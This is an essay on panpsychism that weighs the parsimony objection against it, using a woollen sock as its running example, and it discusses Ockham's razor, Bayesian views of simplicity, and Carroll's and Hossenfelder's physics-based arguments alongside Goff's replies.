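# Panpsychism and the Parsimony Objection

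## What panpsychism says about a sock and its parts

Panpsychism is the view that experience is a fundamental feature of matter and occurs throughout nature, in the smallest particles as well as in people and animals. Forms of it go back to the early Greek philosophers. It was most popular in the nineteenth century, when William James and Gustav Fechner, two founders of modern psychology, each held a version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, Western philosophers gave it little attention from the 1930s to the end of the twentieth century, and took it up again as many of them came to doubt the standard explanations of consciousness.

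The parsimony objection is that panpsychism posits vastly more conscious things than a theory that confines experience to people and animals. The blog Conscious Entities pressed it against the philosopher Philip Goff in *Simply Panpsychism* (2016). Critics add that the further experiences explain nothing. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in Nautilus magazine's *A Clash of Perspectives on Panpsychism*, holds that positing them "just replaces one mystery with another". Defenders reply that panpsychism is the simplest theory with any room for consciousness. To judge between the two sides, we first need to know what experience panpsychists attribute, and to which things.

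A woollen sock consists of knitted threads, each thread of twisted fibres, and each fibre largely of molecules of keratin, a protein. The molecules consist of atoms, and an atom consists of electrons around a nucleus, whose protons and neutrons consist of quarks. Physicists know of nothing smaller inside an electron or a quark, so most panpsychists begin with these particles. A thirty-gram sock contains something like a million fibres and about 10^25 electrons.

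In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism* (2013), the philosopher David Chalmers defines panpsychism as the thesis that some fundamental physical entities are conscious. He suggests that all members of some basic type, such as photons, would have to be conscious, not just one. The Stanford entry's definition is slightly stronger, requiring every material thing to have conscious parts. Neither definition requires a sock, a rock or the Eiffel Tower to be conscious.

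### What experience is

A thing has experience, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that thing. Philosophers usually credit this wording to Thomas Nagel's work of 1974, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Panpsychism* cite an earlier use, in a 1971 publication by Timothy Sprigge and Alan Montefiore. A thing that has experience is a subject. When a wool sock itches, the itch is an experience and the wearer is its subject. The itch only has to feel like something to the wearer, who need not reflect on it, attend to it or remember it.

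The version of panpsychism that philosophers now discuss concerns experience only, so electrons with thoughts or worries are a caricature of it, although a few panpsychists have attributed thought to all matter. Thinking, in the sense philosophers usually have in mind, means taking an attitude to a proposition, such as believing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary or fearing another financial crisis. Many philosophers doubt that even animals do this. Experience can be much simpler. Goff, in *The Case For Panpsychism* (2017), points out that a horse's experience is less complex than a human being's, and a chicken's less complex than a horse's. Further down the scale, experience may at some point switch off, or it may keep fading through insects, plants and bacteria without ever switching off. Panpsychists propose that it continues in this way down to electrons and quarks.

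Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be simpler than an experience of red by about as much as an experience of red is simpler than a stream of conscious thought, and he admits that nobody can yet say much beyond this. If the experience of particles is so unlike anything familiar, one might doubt that it counts as experience, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* traces to a 2006 paper by Amy Kind. The worry is fair, because "something it is like" gets its meaning from human cases. The panpsychist's best answer is probably that an itch is much simpler than a conversation, and its simplicity doesn't make us doubt that it is an experience.

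### Why anyone looks beyond physicalism and dualism

Physicalists hold that what physical science describes is enough to account for consciousness. Suppose a physiologist traced how an itch leads to scratching: wool fibres prick the skin, nerve endings fire, signals reach the brain, and a hand goes down to scratch. This would explain the scratching, but it would not obviously explain why the process feels like an itch, or like anything. Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), where he compared "pain is the firing of C-fibers" (a kind of nerve fibre) with "heat is the motion of molecules". Someone who knows how fast-moving molecules melt ice and make gases expand can see why their motion should be heat. But the firing of C-fibres, Levine argued in a passage that Polger and Sufka quote, fits the feel of pain no more naturally than it would fit some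 other feel. *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, also by Goff, attributes the gap to a difference in concepts. Concepts of brain processes are quantitative and open to any observer, while concepts of experiences are qualitative and belong to the person who has them. Chalmers turns the gap into an argument against physicalism. He argues that the idea of a zombie, a creature physically identical to a person but without experience, contains no contradiction. If such a creature is possible, then the physical facts do not guarantee experience, and physicalism is false. Some physicalists deny that zombies are really conceivable, and others accept that they are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible.

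Dualists accept the gap and conclude that conscious states are non-physical, with special laws of nature tying them to physical states. This view faces the problem of causal exclusion. Many philosophers believe that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. The wearer of the sock feels the itch and pulls the sock off. If signals in the nerves and brain are enough to move the arm, and the itch is something over and above those signals, then the itch isn't needed to cause the movement. Dualists can accept that conscious states have no effects (epiphenomenalism), but then it is a strange coincidence that people say "this itches" just when something does. They can say that the itch and the brain signals are each enough to cause the movement, but then everything people do because of a feeling has two complete causes. Or they can deny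 causal closure, which Chalmers describes as a large bet on the future of physics. He has some sympathy for dualism and regards these problems as objections that dualists have to answer, not as a refutation.

### From what mass does to what mass is

Russellian monism is meant to avoid both difficulties. It is named after Bertrand Russell, who set out its starting point in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). It has a negative step and a positive step.

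The negative step is to point out that physicists characterise mass and charge only by their effects. A thing with mass resists acceleration and attracts other masses, and charged things attract or repel each other. Physicists don't specify what mass or charge is in itself, which philosophers call its intrinsic nature. A ball tends to roll because it is round, and Russellian monists think that an electron's tendencies must likewise have a basis in something. The positive step is to propose that this something accounts for consciousness. On the panpsychist version, mass and charge are, in themselves, forms of experience.

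It is easy to misread the proposal as the claim that an electron in the sock has a mass, a charge and, as a third item, a little feeling. Goff is explicit that this is not what he means: the mass and the charge *are* the electron's experience, and physicists describe the same properties by their effects. (A panpsychist could hold the three-item view, but then the feeling would have no more to do than the dualist's itch.)

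If both steps are right, the explanatory gap is no surprise. A description of what matter does leaves out what matter is, so nobody should expect to derive an itch from that description alone. Causal exclusion is also less of a threat, since the itch belongs to the intrinsic nature of the brain process that moves the arm and so does not compete with it. All of this depends, though, on matter having an intrinsic nature for the second step to describe. Some philosophers hold that mass, like every other basic property, is nothing more than what it does. Chalmers calls such views respectable, and if they are right, matter has no intrinsic nature that could be experiential. A philosopher who accepts that matter has an intrinsic nature still needs a reason to think that this nature is experiential, and Goff's reason is itself an appeal to simplicity.

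Panprotopsychists agree that particles have an intrinsic nature that physics leaves out, but they hold that this nature is not experience and yields experience only when particles combine in a suitable way. This definition alone would include nearly every physicalist, since physicalists also think that things without experience can make up a person who has it. Chalmers therefore adds two conditions. The properties must be different from the structural ones that physicists describe, and someone who knew all about them must be able in principle to work out what the resulting experience would be like. It is unclear what these properties are. Perhaps the most promising proposal, according to the Stanford entry on panpsychism, is that they are qualities such as the redness in an experience of red, which exist in basic matter without anyone experiencing them. On this kind of view, a sock presumably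 contains no experience at any level, though its electrons have the properties that can yield experience in other combinations.

### How small experiences relate to large ones

Panpsychists disagree about how the wearer's itch relates to the particles in the wearer's brain. Chalmers calls the experience of particles microexperience and that of people and animals macroexperience. Constitutive panpsychists hold that macroexperience consists in microexperience. The Stanford entry compares this to a party at Bill's house, which consists in Bill and his friends dancing and drinking, with nothing further needed. On this view, the itch likewise exists once the right particles with the right experiences are in the right arrangement.

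Emergent panpsychists hold that the itch is something new that arises from the particles by a basic law of nature. Philosophers call this strong emergence. Such a law might be that whenever conscious particles are arranged in a certain way, the whole comes to have a certain kind of experience.

Both camps inherit a problem from the theories they hoped to replace. If the itch is something added to the particles' experiences, and the particles were enough to move the arm without it, causal exclusion returns. If the itch is nothing over and above the particles' experiences, panpsychists have to explain how many small experiences could make up one larger one, which is the combination problem. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff prefers a form of cosmopsychism, on which the fundamental subject is the universe as a whole rather than the particle. Cosmopsychists must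 then explain how one vast experience allows for the separate experiences of people.

### Particles, threads and the whole sock

In *The Rainforest Is Teeming with Consciousness* (2019), an essay he adapted for Nautilus from his book *Galileo's Error*, Goff complains that people take panpsychists to believe in socks that suffer from existential angst. "Most panpsychists will deny that your socks are conscious," he writes, while they assert that socks are ultimately made of things that are. Panpsychists believe that the fundamental constituents of the physical world have experience, but they need not believe that every random arrangement of those constituents forms a further subject. Raymond Tallis reports the same position in his review of the book, *Galileo's Error by Philip Goff*, and extends it to clouds and pebbles. Goff offers no survey to support "most", so the remark is best read as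 an informed description of his colleagues' views, not as an argument that socks lack experience.

The biologist Jerry Coyne quoted Goff's passage in his blog post *Panpsychism again?* (2021) and could not see why, for Goff, trees made of conscious particles are conscious but socks made of conscious particles are not. Goff does have a reason for the difference. Later in the essay Coyne quoted, he cites research by Suzanne Simard, Monica Gagliano and Ariel Novoplansky as showing that plants communicate, learn and remember, none of which a sock does. But Goff invites the confusion when he writes that if panpsychism is true, the rainforest is teeming with consciousness, as though the trees' consciousness followed from that of their particles. He also gives no general rule for which arrangements of particles make a subject, so Coyne's question, "How does that work?", is reasonable.

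Much of the puzzle goes away if we ask separately whether the sock's particles have experience, whether its fibres and threads do, and whether the sock itself does.

Someone who thinks a sock's particles are conscious is a panpsychist, or very nearly one. That view doesn't settle whether the sock is conscious, because wholes often lack properties that all their parts have. Every fibre in a sock is thinner than a pencil, for example, but the sock is not. A constitutive panpsychist has to decide whether particles knitted into a sock make up a conscious whole in much the way that people gathered together make up a party. For an emergent panpsychist, the answer depends on whether the laws of nature give rise to consciousness in a sock. Some philosophers think that any collection of conscious parts is itself conscious, so they count the sock as conscious, along with any larger collection of conscious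 parts.

Goff's sentence covers the sock and its ultimate parts but not the threads and fibres in between. Someone who agreed with him about the sock and its ultimate parts could still think that a thread, a fibre or a single molecule of keratin has experience. The number of subjects added to the world also depends greatly on which things have experience. If the electrons in a thirty-gram sock do, that adds about 10^25 subjects, not counting quarks. If its fibres do, that adds another million or so, and the sock itself would add one.

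## What makes one theory simpler than another

Critics who raise the parsimony objection say that panpsychism posits too many conscious things, such as the 10^25 electrons in a sock. Whether they are right depends on what makes a theory simple and on why anyone should expect the simpler of two theories to be true.

The objection is based on Occam's razor, named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English friar. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes him, in translation, as writing that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The better-known wording, that entities must not be multiplied beyond necessity, comes from the Irish Franciscan John Punch, who published it in 1639.

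Ockham's razor counts against entities only when they are "beyond necessity", so it applies only between theories that explain the data equally well. Suppose someone finds small holes in a woollen sock. Moths would explain the holes, and adding a mouse would explain nothing more, so the razor favours moths alone. If there are also droppings in the drawer, moths no longer explain everything, and the razor gives no reason to leave out the mouse. Part of the dispute about panpsychism is therefore whether experience in particles helps explain anything that theories without it leave unexplained.

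### Kinds of simplicity

A theory is qualitatively parsimonious when it posits few kinds of thing. Blaming only moths for the holes in a sweater is qualitatively simpler than blaming moths and beetles. A theory is quantitatively parsimonious when it posits few things of each kind, so blaming two moths is quantitatively simpler than blaming two hundred.

*Ideological parsimony* (Cowling 2012) distinguishes the entities a theory posits from its ideology, the primitive concepts it uses without defining them. A yarn merchant who takes "thicker than" as undefined can define "thinner than" (one thread is thinner than another if the other is thicker than it) and "as thick as" (neither is thicker than the other). A merchant who leaves all three undefined believes in the same threads but has a less simple theory. Basic principles count too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*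 uses the word "elegance" for having few and concise ones. J. J. C. Smart complained in 1959 that dualists need a large number of special laws to connect brain states with experiences. *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer 2009) notes that Smart later changed his mind about this appeal to simplicity.

Ad hoc additions, made only to save a theory from an objection, also make the theory less simple. If nobody ever finds a moth in the drawer, a defender of the moth theory can add that these moths hide whenever the drawer opens. *Is Panpsychism Simple?* (Taylor 2018) treats avoiding such additions as part of simplicity, along with qualitative and quantitative parsimony, and uses all three to compare panpsychism with panprotopsychism.

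A theory can be simple in one of these ways and extravagant in another. The philosopher David Lewis held that countless other worlds exist, as real as the actual one, so his theory has very little quantitative parsimony. But the other worlds are the same kind of thing as this one, and Lewis could use them to do without other basic kinds. For example, he took a proposition to be a set of worlds. A similar difficulty arises in research on chimpanzees. Some researchers think that chimpanzees form beliefs about what an experimenter can see, and others think that they only learn how experimenters behave. The second view credits chimpanzees with fewer abilities but needs a different explanation for each experiment, while the first uses one explanation for them all. It is hard to say which view is simpler overall, and anyone who claims that panpsychism is simpler or less simple than its rivals ought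 to specify the kind of simplicity.

Some of these kinds of simplicity may also overlap. A theory that adds a new kind of thing often needs a new undefined notion to describe it. Finocchiaro (2020), in *A Puzzle About Parsimony*, suggests that sensible appeals to fewer kinds and to fewer notions concern the same feature of reality, its metaphysical structure. If so, a philosopher who credits a theory separately for each counts one advantage twice.

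### One neutrino or seventeen million

Panpsychists add so many subjects to the world that it matters whether a theory is better for positing fewer things, or only for positing fewer kinds of thing. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), Lewis agreed that positing few kinds is good in a philosophical or scientific hypothesis, but wrote, "I recognise no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony". If he is right, a panpsychist who has admitted one conscious electron can admit the other 10^25 in a sock without making the theory any worse in terms of parsimony.

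Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, answers him with a case from physics. In beta decay, the nucleus of a radioactive atom emits an electron. Physicists in the 1920s and 1930s found that the nucleus lost more energy than the electron carried off. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy in such reactions. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an undetected particle carried off the missing energy, and Enrico Fermi developed this idea into the theory of the neutrino. The neutrino also accounted for a missing half unit of spin, another quantity physicists take to be conserved. Later experiments confirmed that the particle exists.

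Pauli and Fermi explained the energy missing in beta decay by supposing that one neutrino left with each electron. Two neutrinos with half of the missing energy each would also have fitted the measurements, and so would seventeen million with a seventeen-millionth each. These theories all add one new kind of particle, so they are equal in qualitative parsimony. Every neutrino in the seventeen-million theory is needed, since removing one would leave a little energy unaccounted for. Yet that theory is plainly worse than the theory with one neutrino. Nolan adds that if the number of neutrinos made no difference, Pauli and Fermi should have suspended judgement about it, but they saw no need to.

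Nolan's other case is Amedeo Avogadro's 1811 proposal that molecules of hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen contain two atoms each. Two was the smallest number that fitted the volumes in which these gases combine, but any larger even number would also have fitted. Nolan also argues that we have to count the entities of each kind separately. Many philosophers believe in infinitely many numbers and sets, so if only the total mattered, adding seventeen million neutrinos would make their theories no less simple.

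Nolan admits that he can't explain why fewer is better. Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, offers an explanation for cases like the neutrino. He compares one neutrino of spin 1/2 with ten neutrinos of spin 1/20. Either theory accounts for the half unit of spin missing in beta decay. But physicists in the 1930s were studying many other decays, and they never found 1/20 or 9/20 of a unit missing. A physicist who believes in the single neutrino can explain this simply by supposing that no particles have such small spins, while one who believes in the ten has to explain why the small neutrinos never escape singly or in groups of nine. Adding a law that neutrinos always leave in tens would help, but it would be one more basic principle that itself needs explaining.

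Baker acknowledges that his explanation has limits. It applies when identical things add up to produce an effect and nobody has yet had reason to believe in things of that kind. If physicists had already accepted particles of both spins, he thinks, the preference for one over ten would be much weaker or disappear. The missing energy doesn't help his argument, because a neutrino's energy varies from case to case. The explanation also doesn't cover an astronomer choosing between one unseen planet and several, since planets differ and their pulls can cancel out, although Baker still thinks one planet is the better guess.

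On Baker's account, a large number of entities counts against a theory when it leaves something unexplained. Panpsychists and their critics believe in the same number of electrons, so a critic who relied on Baker would have to point to something that is harder to explain if electrons are conscious. Jonathan Schaffer has proposed changing Ockham's razor so that it counts only fundamental things. Baron and Tallant (2018) oppose this change in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*.

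### Simplicity and the odds

With a little probability theory we can work out how much a theory's simplicity is worth against other evidence. Let S be the simpler of two theories, C the less simple one, and E some evidence. By Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability:

P(S | E) / P(C | E) = (P(S) / P(C)) × (P(E | S) / P(E | C))

P(S) is the prior probability of S, meaning its probability before the evidence, and P(S | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | S) is how probable the evidence is if S is true, or how strongly S predicts it. The odds between two theories after the evidence equal their prior odds times the ratio of how strongly each predicts the evidence.

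Suppose the owner of the sock drawer is sure that moths have been in it and wonders whether a mouse has too. She gives "moths and no mouse" a probability of 75% and "moths and a mouse" 25%, so the odds are 3 to 1 for the simpler theory. Then she finds small round holes. Moths make such holes whether or not there is a mouse, so suppose both theories give the holes a probability of 80%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. When two theories predict the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more probable afterward only if it was more probable before.

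Next she finds a ragged tear at the toe. She would have expected such a tear with a probability of 20% if there were no mouse and 80% if there were one. The odds against a mouse are now 3 × 1/4, or 3 to 4, so the probability of a mouse has risen from 25% to 4/7, about 57%. The less simple theory started out a third as probable as the simpler one, but it made the evidence four times as probable, so it is now slightly ahead. A panpsychist who admits that panpsychism is extravagant can still hope to win in the same way, but only by finding something that it predicts better than its rivals do.

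Simple theories can also gain from the second ratio. Suppose S allows only two possible observations, C allows those and two others, and each theory makes all the observations it allows equally likely. If we observe one of the first two, its probability is 1/2 under S and 1/4 under C, so the odds shift by a factor of two towards S. Huemer, who gives this example, attributes the shift to risk, because either of the other two observations would have refuted S, whereas none of the four could have refuted C.

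In another of Huemer's examples, a lamp and a computer go off at the same moment. A power failure is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash, because it would be a coincidence for two independent failures to happen together. Now suppose the owner comes home after six months away and finds both off. The power failure is still the simpler explanation, but separate failures are now more probable, because the bulb and the computer had half a year in which to fail, while a power failure would have to have started shortly before the owner's return. Huemer observes that once we have compared the probabilities, we have no reason to give the power failure extra credit for being simple.

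### Whether the razor works in philosophy

Huemer thinks the most promising explanation of why simplicity counts in science is that simple theories make sharper predictions. He considers three other explanations and asks whether any of the four would support the common argument that physicalism is better than dualism because it has fewer kinds of property or substance.

One argument for favoring simpler theories is that scientists favor them and have been very successful, so the preference is probably a good one. But philosophers have no comparable record of agreement or successful prediction, and without knowing why simplicity works in science, we can't assume that it works elsewhere.

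Another argument for favouring simpler theories starts from the fact that there is a limit to how simple a theory can be but not to how complicated. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so over an endless series of ever more complicated theories they must eventually approach zero, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This reasoning suits an astronomer deciding how many new planets to posit. But physicalism and dualism aren't steps in an endless series. Huemer sees them as two of four main answers to the question of how mental states relate to physical ones. The others are idealism, on which everything is fundamentally mental, and neutral monism, on which the fundamental things are neither mental nor physical.

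A third account depends on complicated theories outnumbering simple ones. If each level of complexity has about the same probability, each complicated theory gets a smaller share because its level contains more theories. But among the four answers, three have a single basic kind of state and only dualism has two, so dividing the probability this way would favour dualism. Huemer concludes only that the division is too arbitrary to support either side.

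The remaining reason to prefer a simpler theory is that it makes sharper predictions. But dualists can adjust their special laws to fit whatever connections scientists find between brains and experiences, and physicalists can just as easily adjust their view of which brain states constitute which experiences, so physicalism's predictions are no sharper. Huemer infers that the preference for fewer kinds of thing in philosophy is probably a matter of taste, and that the burden is on its defenders to show otherwise.

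Elliott Sober reaches a milder conclusion in *Ockham's Razors* (2015), defending parsimony only where it serves some other aim. He finds two main ways it can. The simpler theory may predict the evidence more strongly, as in the formula above, or it may predict new data more accurately. It can predict new data better because a curve with many adjustable numbers will also fit the chance errors in the old data. Steel (2016), in a review of the book, emphasises that whether either holds in a given case depends on assumptions about the subject.

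Sober accepts some philosophical appeals to parsimony. He argues that the identity theory, on which mental states are brain states, would predict more accurately than dualism because it has fewer adjustable parts. But Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, quotes him as saying that he often raises an eyebrow at philosophical appeals to parsimony that have no counterpart in science.

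Sober also distinguishes two principles called the razor. Someone who has no need of the mouse may suspend judgement about it (the razor of silence) or conclude that there is no mouse (the razor of denial). The razor of silence is easier to justify, because "there are moths" is true whenever "there are moths and a mouse" is true, and so can't be less probable. That doesn't support "there is no mouse". If physicists have no need of experience in electrons, the razor of silence leaves open whether electrons have any. A critic of panpsychism who concludes that they have none is using the razor of denial.

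In one of several replies to Huemer and Sober, Lange objects that they considered only arguments about what exists. Philosophers also appeal to simplicity when they try to state the norms of a practice. For example, when they ask why some justified true beliefs fall short of knowledge, they look for a single missing condition rather than a separate one for each troublesome case. Lange argues that the scientific reasons for preferring simplicity carry over to this work, and that simplicity will therefore probably matter for questions about existence too. Panpsychism is a theory about what exists, so only this last and most tentative step applies to it.

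Another reply is that physicalism does risk being wrong, because physicalists normally have to accept that the physical world is causally closed, while dualists may accept or deny this. Evidence for closure should therefore favour physicalism over dualism. Huemer objects that scientists haven't yet found complete physical explanations of what brains and people do. That is true, but incomplete evidence can still change how probable a theory is. The reply doesn't help physicalists against constitutive panpsychists, who can also accept closure.

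The most convincing reply comes from Goff's *The Simplicity Argument for Panpsychism* (2017). Goff starts with the standard model, physicists' current theory of particles, and adds one angel that can't affect the physical world. Adding two angels instead makes another theory, adding three makes another, and so on without end. All of these theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could decide between them. Anyone who accepts the standard model and rejects the angels has therefore used Ockham's razor.

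Huemer could agree with this much, because the angel theories form the kind of endless series in which probabilities have to decrease. But this alone doesn't justify how strongly we doubt that undetectable angels exist. Suppose that "no angels" has a probability of 1/2, "one angel" 1/4, "two angels" 1/8, and so on. These add up to 1, and the probability that there is at least one undetectable angel is still 1/2. Most of us think it is far less likely than that, so we must be relying on something else.

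In a review of *Ockham's Razors* for the journal *Mind*, the philosopher Joel Velasco imagines creatures called "can't see ums", which are so afraid of humans and so good at hiding that we would expect no evidence of them even if they existed. He thinks we should believe there are none, and that this belief rests on a default rule against hypotheses with nothing in their favour. His suggestion is plausible, and scientists seem to follow some such rule. When they found that they could explain living things without vital forces, they rejected vital forces rather than staying agnostic about them. Goff's example from science is Einstein's special relativity, which replaced a theory by Hendrik Lorentz that made the same predictions. Lorentz's theory included the aether, an undetectable medium filling space, and physicists who followed Einstein gave up the aether.

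Velasco doubts that either of Sober's two justifications covers all cases like these, and suggests that the razor may need no deeper justification here. If he is right, philosophers need the razor, and it is safest to use against things that explain nothing. Goff uses the angels to defend panpsychism, but a critic can use them too. If an electron's experience makes no difference to anything, we seem to have no more reason to believe in it than in the angels.

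## The objection that experience in particles does no work

Many critics complain that an electron's experience would do no work. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who thought science could explain consciousness completely, once made this complaint as a joke, which the philosopher Walter Veit retells in *Is consciousness everywhere?* (2026). Goff had told him that panpsychism contradicted nothing Dennett believed about evolution or the brain and only added an intrinsic nature to the processes he described. Dennett asked whether there was any grant money for this extra work. Goff said there was quite a lot, and Dennett answered that it sounded attractive, "because there's no work to do!"

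Without the joke, the objection is:

1. Physicists and chemists can predict how a wool fibre behaves without mentioning experience.
2. If adding something to a theory changes none of its predictions, we should drop the addition.
3. So we should drop the experience of the fibre's particles.

### Predicting a wool fibre

A wool fibre stretches when pulled because the coiled keratin molecules inside it straighten out. In damp air it takes up water and gives off a little heat, because water molecules bind to the keratin. Chemists explain both effects by the charges, masses and arrangement of the particles. They have to use approximations, since nobody can solve the basic equations for a whole fibre, but none of the approximations includes a term for experience.

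There is good reason to think the basic equations would be enough. *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, by the physicist Sean Carroll (2021), relies on the Core Theory, which combines the standard model with Einstein's account of gravity for cases where gravity is weak. Experiments have confirmed the theory for interactions in which particles exchange up to 10^11 electron volts of energy. Chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100 electron volts. For the theory to fail in a fibre, physicists would have to be wrong about the energies at which it holds by a factor of more than a billion.

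Brains are a harder case. Goff's *Putting Consciousness First*, a set of replies to critics, leaves open whether brains have causal powers that nobody could predict from their particles. One pixel of a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons, so neuroscientists can't yet tell whether ordinary chemistry accounts for everything a brain does. Carroll thinks such powers are incompatible with the Core Theory, in which a field responds only to other fields at the same point, so an electron would behave the same way in a rock and in a brain. Goff answers that the new powers would supplement the theory without changing it. But he accepts that someone who relied on the Core Theory alone would then mispredict where the particles in a brain go, and most physicists would call that a failure of the theory. This dispute is about brains, so it gives no reason to doubt that chemists can leave experience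 out when they study wool.

### Additions that change no prediction

The rule that we should drop whatever changes no prediction is less secure. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder comes close to endorsing it. According to the Blog of the APA's *Do Philosophers Feel Bad For You?* (2023), she holds that we never need to assume something unobservable to explain what we observe, and that "science cannot make any statements about the existence of something we can't observe". The post likens this to instrumentalism, the view that electrons are devices for making predictions and we need not ask whether they exist. The philosopher Jenann Ismael, who reviewed Hossenfelder's book *Existential Physics*, finds her test unclear. If "observable" means visible to the naked eye, and a thing is necessary only when no other explanation is possible, the test rules out electrons and the mouths of dust mites.

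Even if we accept Hossenfelder's remark about what science can say, it supports only silence about experience in electrons, not denial of it.

The rule also fails in ordinary cases. Suppose someone explains the holes in a sock by saying that everything in the drawer happens exactly as if there were moths, although there are none. This theory makes the same predictions as the theory that there are moths, so if prediction were all that mattered, we could stop believing in the moths. We believe in them because they explain the holes, and the "as if" theory doesn't.

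Goff adds that physicalism is no more testable than panpsychism. Experimenters can find out which brain activity goes with which experience, but physicalists, dualists and panpsychists can all accept the results. Someone who dropped every claim that changed no prediction would have to drop physicalism too and keep only the equations. Matthew Segall similarly writes in footnotes2plato's *Heaven Save Us from Metaphysics in Denial* that "the inference from model to ontology is always a philosophical move".

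Ockham's razor is a better rule because it allows additions that help explain something. A critic who uses it against panpsychism has to show that experience in particles is an addition, and that it doesn't help explain anything, including people's experience.

### Happy and sad electrons

Some physicists think this argument is unnecessary because experiments have already ruled out experience in particles. Hossenfelder argues for this in *Electrons don't think* (2019), a post on her blog, Backreaction. The number of particles of a given type that a collision produces depends on how many variants of that type exist. This holds even if physicists can't tell the variants apart, because collisions produce all of them. An electron has two variants of spin. If it could also have different thoughts, there would be more variants, and physicists would long ago have counted more electrons than the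 standard model predicts.

Hossenfelder considers three ways physicists could have overlooked something new. New particles might be too heavy to produce, or might interact too weakly to detect, but neither applies to the electron, which physicists produce and detect all the time. The third possibility is that the electron has parts bound together so tightly that nobody has separated them. It could then have hidden inner states, but reaching them would take far more energy than a brain has available, so they couldn't contribute to human consciousness.

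Carroll makes the same argument with electrons that can be "happy" or "sad". When physicists calculate how particles scatter off each other, they add up the contributions of all the states a particle can be in. Adding happy and sad versions would double the number of states and change the results, but experiments already agree with the calculation for two states.

If electrons could also differ in what they experience, chemistry would change. No two electrons in an atom can be in exactly the same state, a rule that Wolfgang Pauli formulated in 1925. Since an electron's spin can be up or down, an atom's lowest orbital, roughly the place closest to the nucleus, has room for two electrons. Helium's two electrons fill it, which is why helium hardly reacts with anything. Suppose each electron could also be happy or sad. There would then be four combinations of spin and mood, so four electrons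 would fit. Helium's lowest orbital would be half empty, and the first inert element would be beryllium, which has four electrons. Two of carbon's six electrons fill the lowest orbital, leaving four to form bonds. If the lowest orbital took four, carbon would have only two left for bonding and could not form the chains that make up keratin, so there would be no wool.

The happy and sad states would have this effect as long as electrons could differ in them, even if the states exerted no force. So if the mental states of electrons can vary independently of their physical states, we should see the consequences in every chemistry laboratory, and we don't.

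Carroll considers a few ways a panpsychist could respond. All electrons might be in the same mental state, such as happiness, but then that state would have no effect on anything. Mental states might be entirely unlike physical ones, but then it is unclear what they are like. Or the laws of physics might need changing, so that mental states alter an electron's mass or charge, or the odds of quantum events. Carroll doesn't rule this out, but he asks anyone who proposes it to write down the equations and explain what happens to the conservation of energy.

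The argument is sound against mental states that vary independently of physical ones, but Hossenfelder overstates it when she concludes that electrons aren't conscious. She assumes that a conscious particle must be able to change, because "it's hard to have an inner life with only one thought". Goff sees nothing incoherent in a very simple mind whose experience never changes. An electron also doesn't need extra states to have more than one experience. If having spin up is one experience and having spin down is another, the electron has two experiences but still only two spin states, and helium stays inert. Panpsychists can therefore accept all the evidence from particle physics if they tie experience to properties that physicists already recognise. The critic will then say that the experience does nothing.

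### Identity, not addition

Goff replied under Hossenfelder's post that, as a Russellian monist, he takes spin and charge to be forms of consciousness, so he adds no further property to the electron. Hossenfelder called this "verbal gymnastics" and argued that renaming spin "consciousness" leaves us with the standard model and no panpsychism. She told another commenter that if panpsychists only want to call particles conscious, without any consequences, she finds that silly but has no objection.

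In *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?* (2019), a post on his blog Conscience and Consciousness, Goff compares physics to a mathematical model in economics. The model has symbols for labour and prices but leaves out what labour is like for the people who do it. Pointing out that real people are working doesn't add an item to the model, because one of its symbols already stands for their work. In *Putting Consciousness First*, he compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of.

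This reply addresses one of Carroll's arguments. He points out that if a physical state always produces the same mental state, which then causes some behaviour, we can leave out the middle step and say that the physical state causes the behaviour. On Goff's view the physical state and the mental state are the same state, so there is no middle step to leave out. When charges hold a keratin molecule together, on this view, experiences hold it together, because the charges are experiences. Simpson (2024), defending a form of cosmopsychism in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, also argues against Carroll that a mental side to reality needn't change any physical law.

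So the experience, unlike the angels, is not idle, since it does everything that mass and charge do. Whether this gives us a reason to believe in it is a separate question. After a debate with Goff in 2021, Carroll wrote *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, which describes two tables that differ only in material, one wood and one iron, each holding up a coffee cup. The iron helps hold up its cup, but its being iron isn't why the cup stays up, since wood does just as well. Likewise, Carroll concluded, we can't credit consciousness for our behaviour if a world without it would behave in the same way. Goff answered in *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021) that a program can run on different computers, but this doesn't mean that the hardware of any of them does nothing.

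I think both are right, but about different things. The ribbed cuff of a woollen sock grips the ankle because of how it is knitted, and a cotton cuff with the same ribbing would grip too. In the woollen sock, the wool does the gripping, as Goff would insist. But someone who knows only that the cuff grips can't tell whether it is wool or cotton. Similarly, even if the experience of electrons does everything that charge does, the behaviour of charged things is no evidence for that experience.

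Goff concedes the point about prediction. He agrees that his view and its rivals are equivalent for a science that deals only with behaviour, and objects only to the assumption that such a science describes everything. Veit compares panpsychism to "chmess", Dennett's name for a variant of chess that nobody plays, which has its own truths but no importance. The comparison is fair if we only want to predict how things behave. Veit also writes that panpsychists urge us to revolutionise or abandon physics, but this isn't true of Goff.

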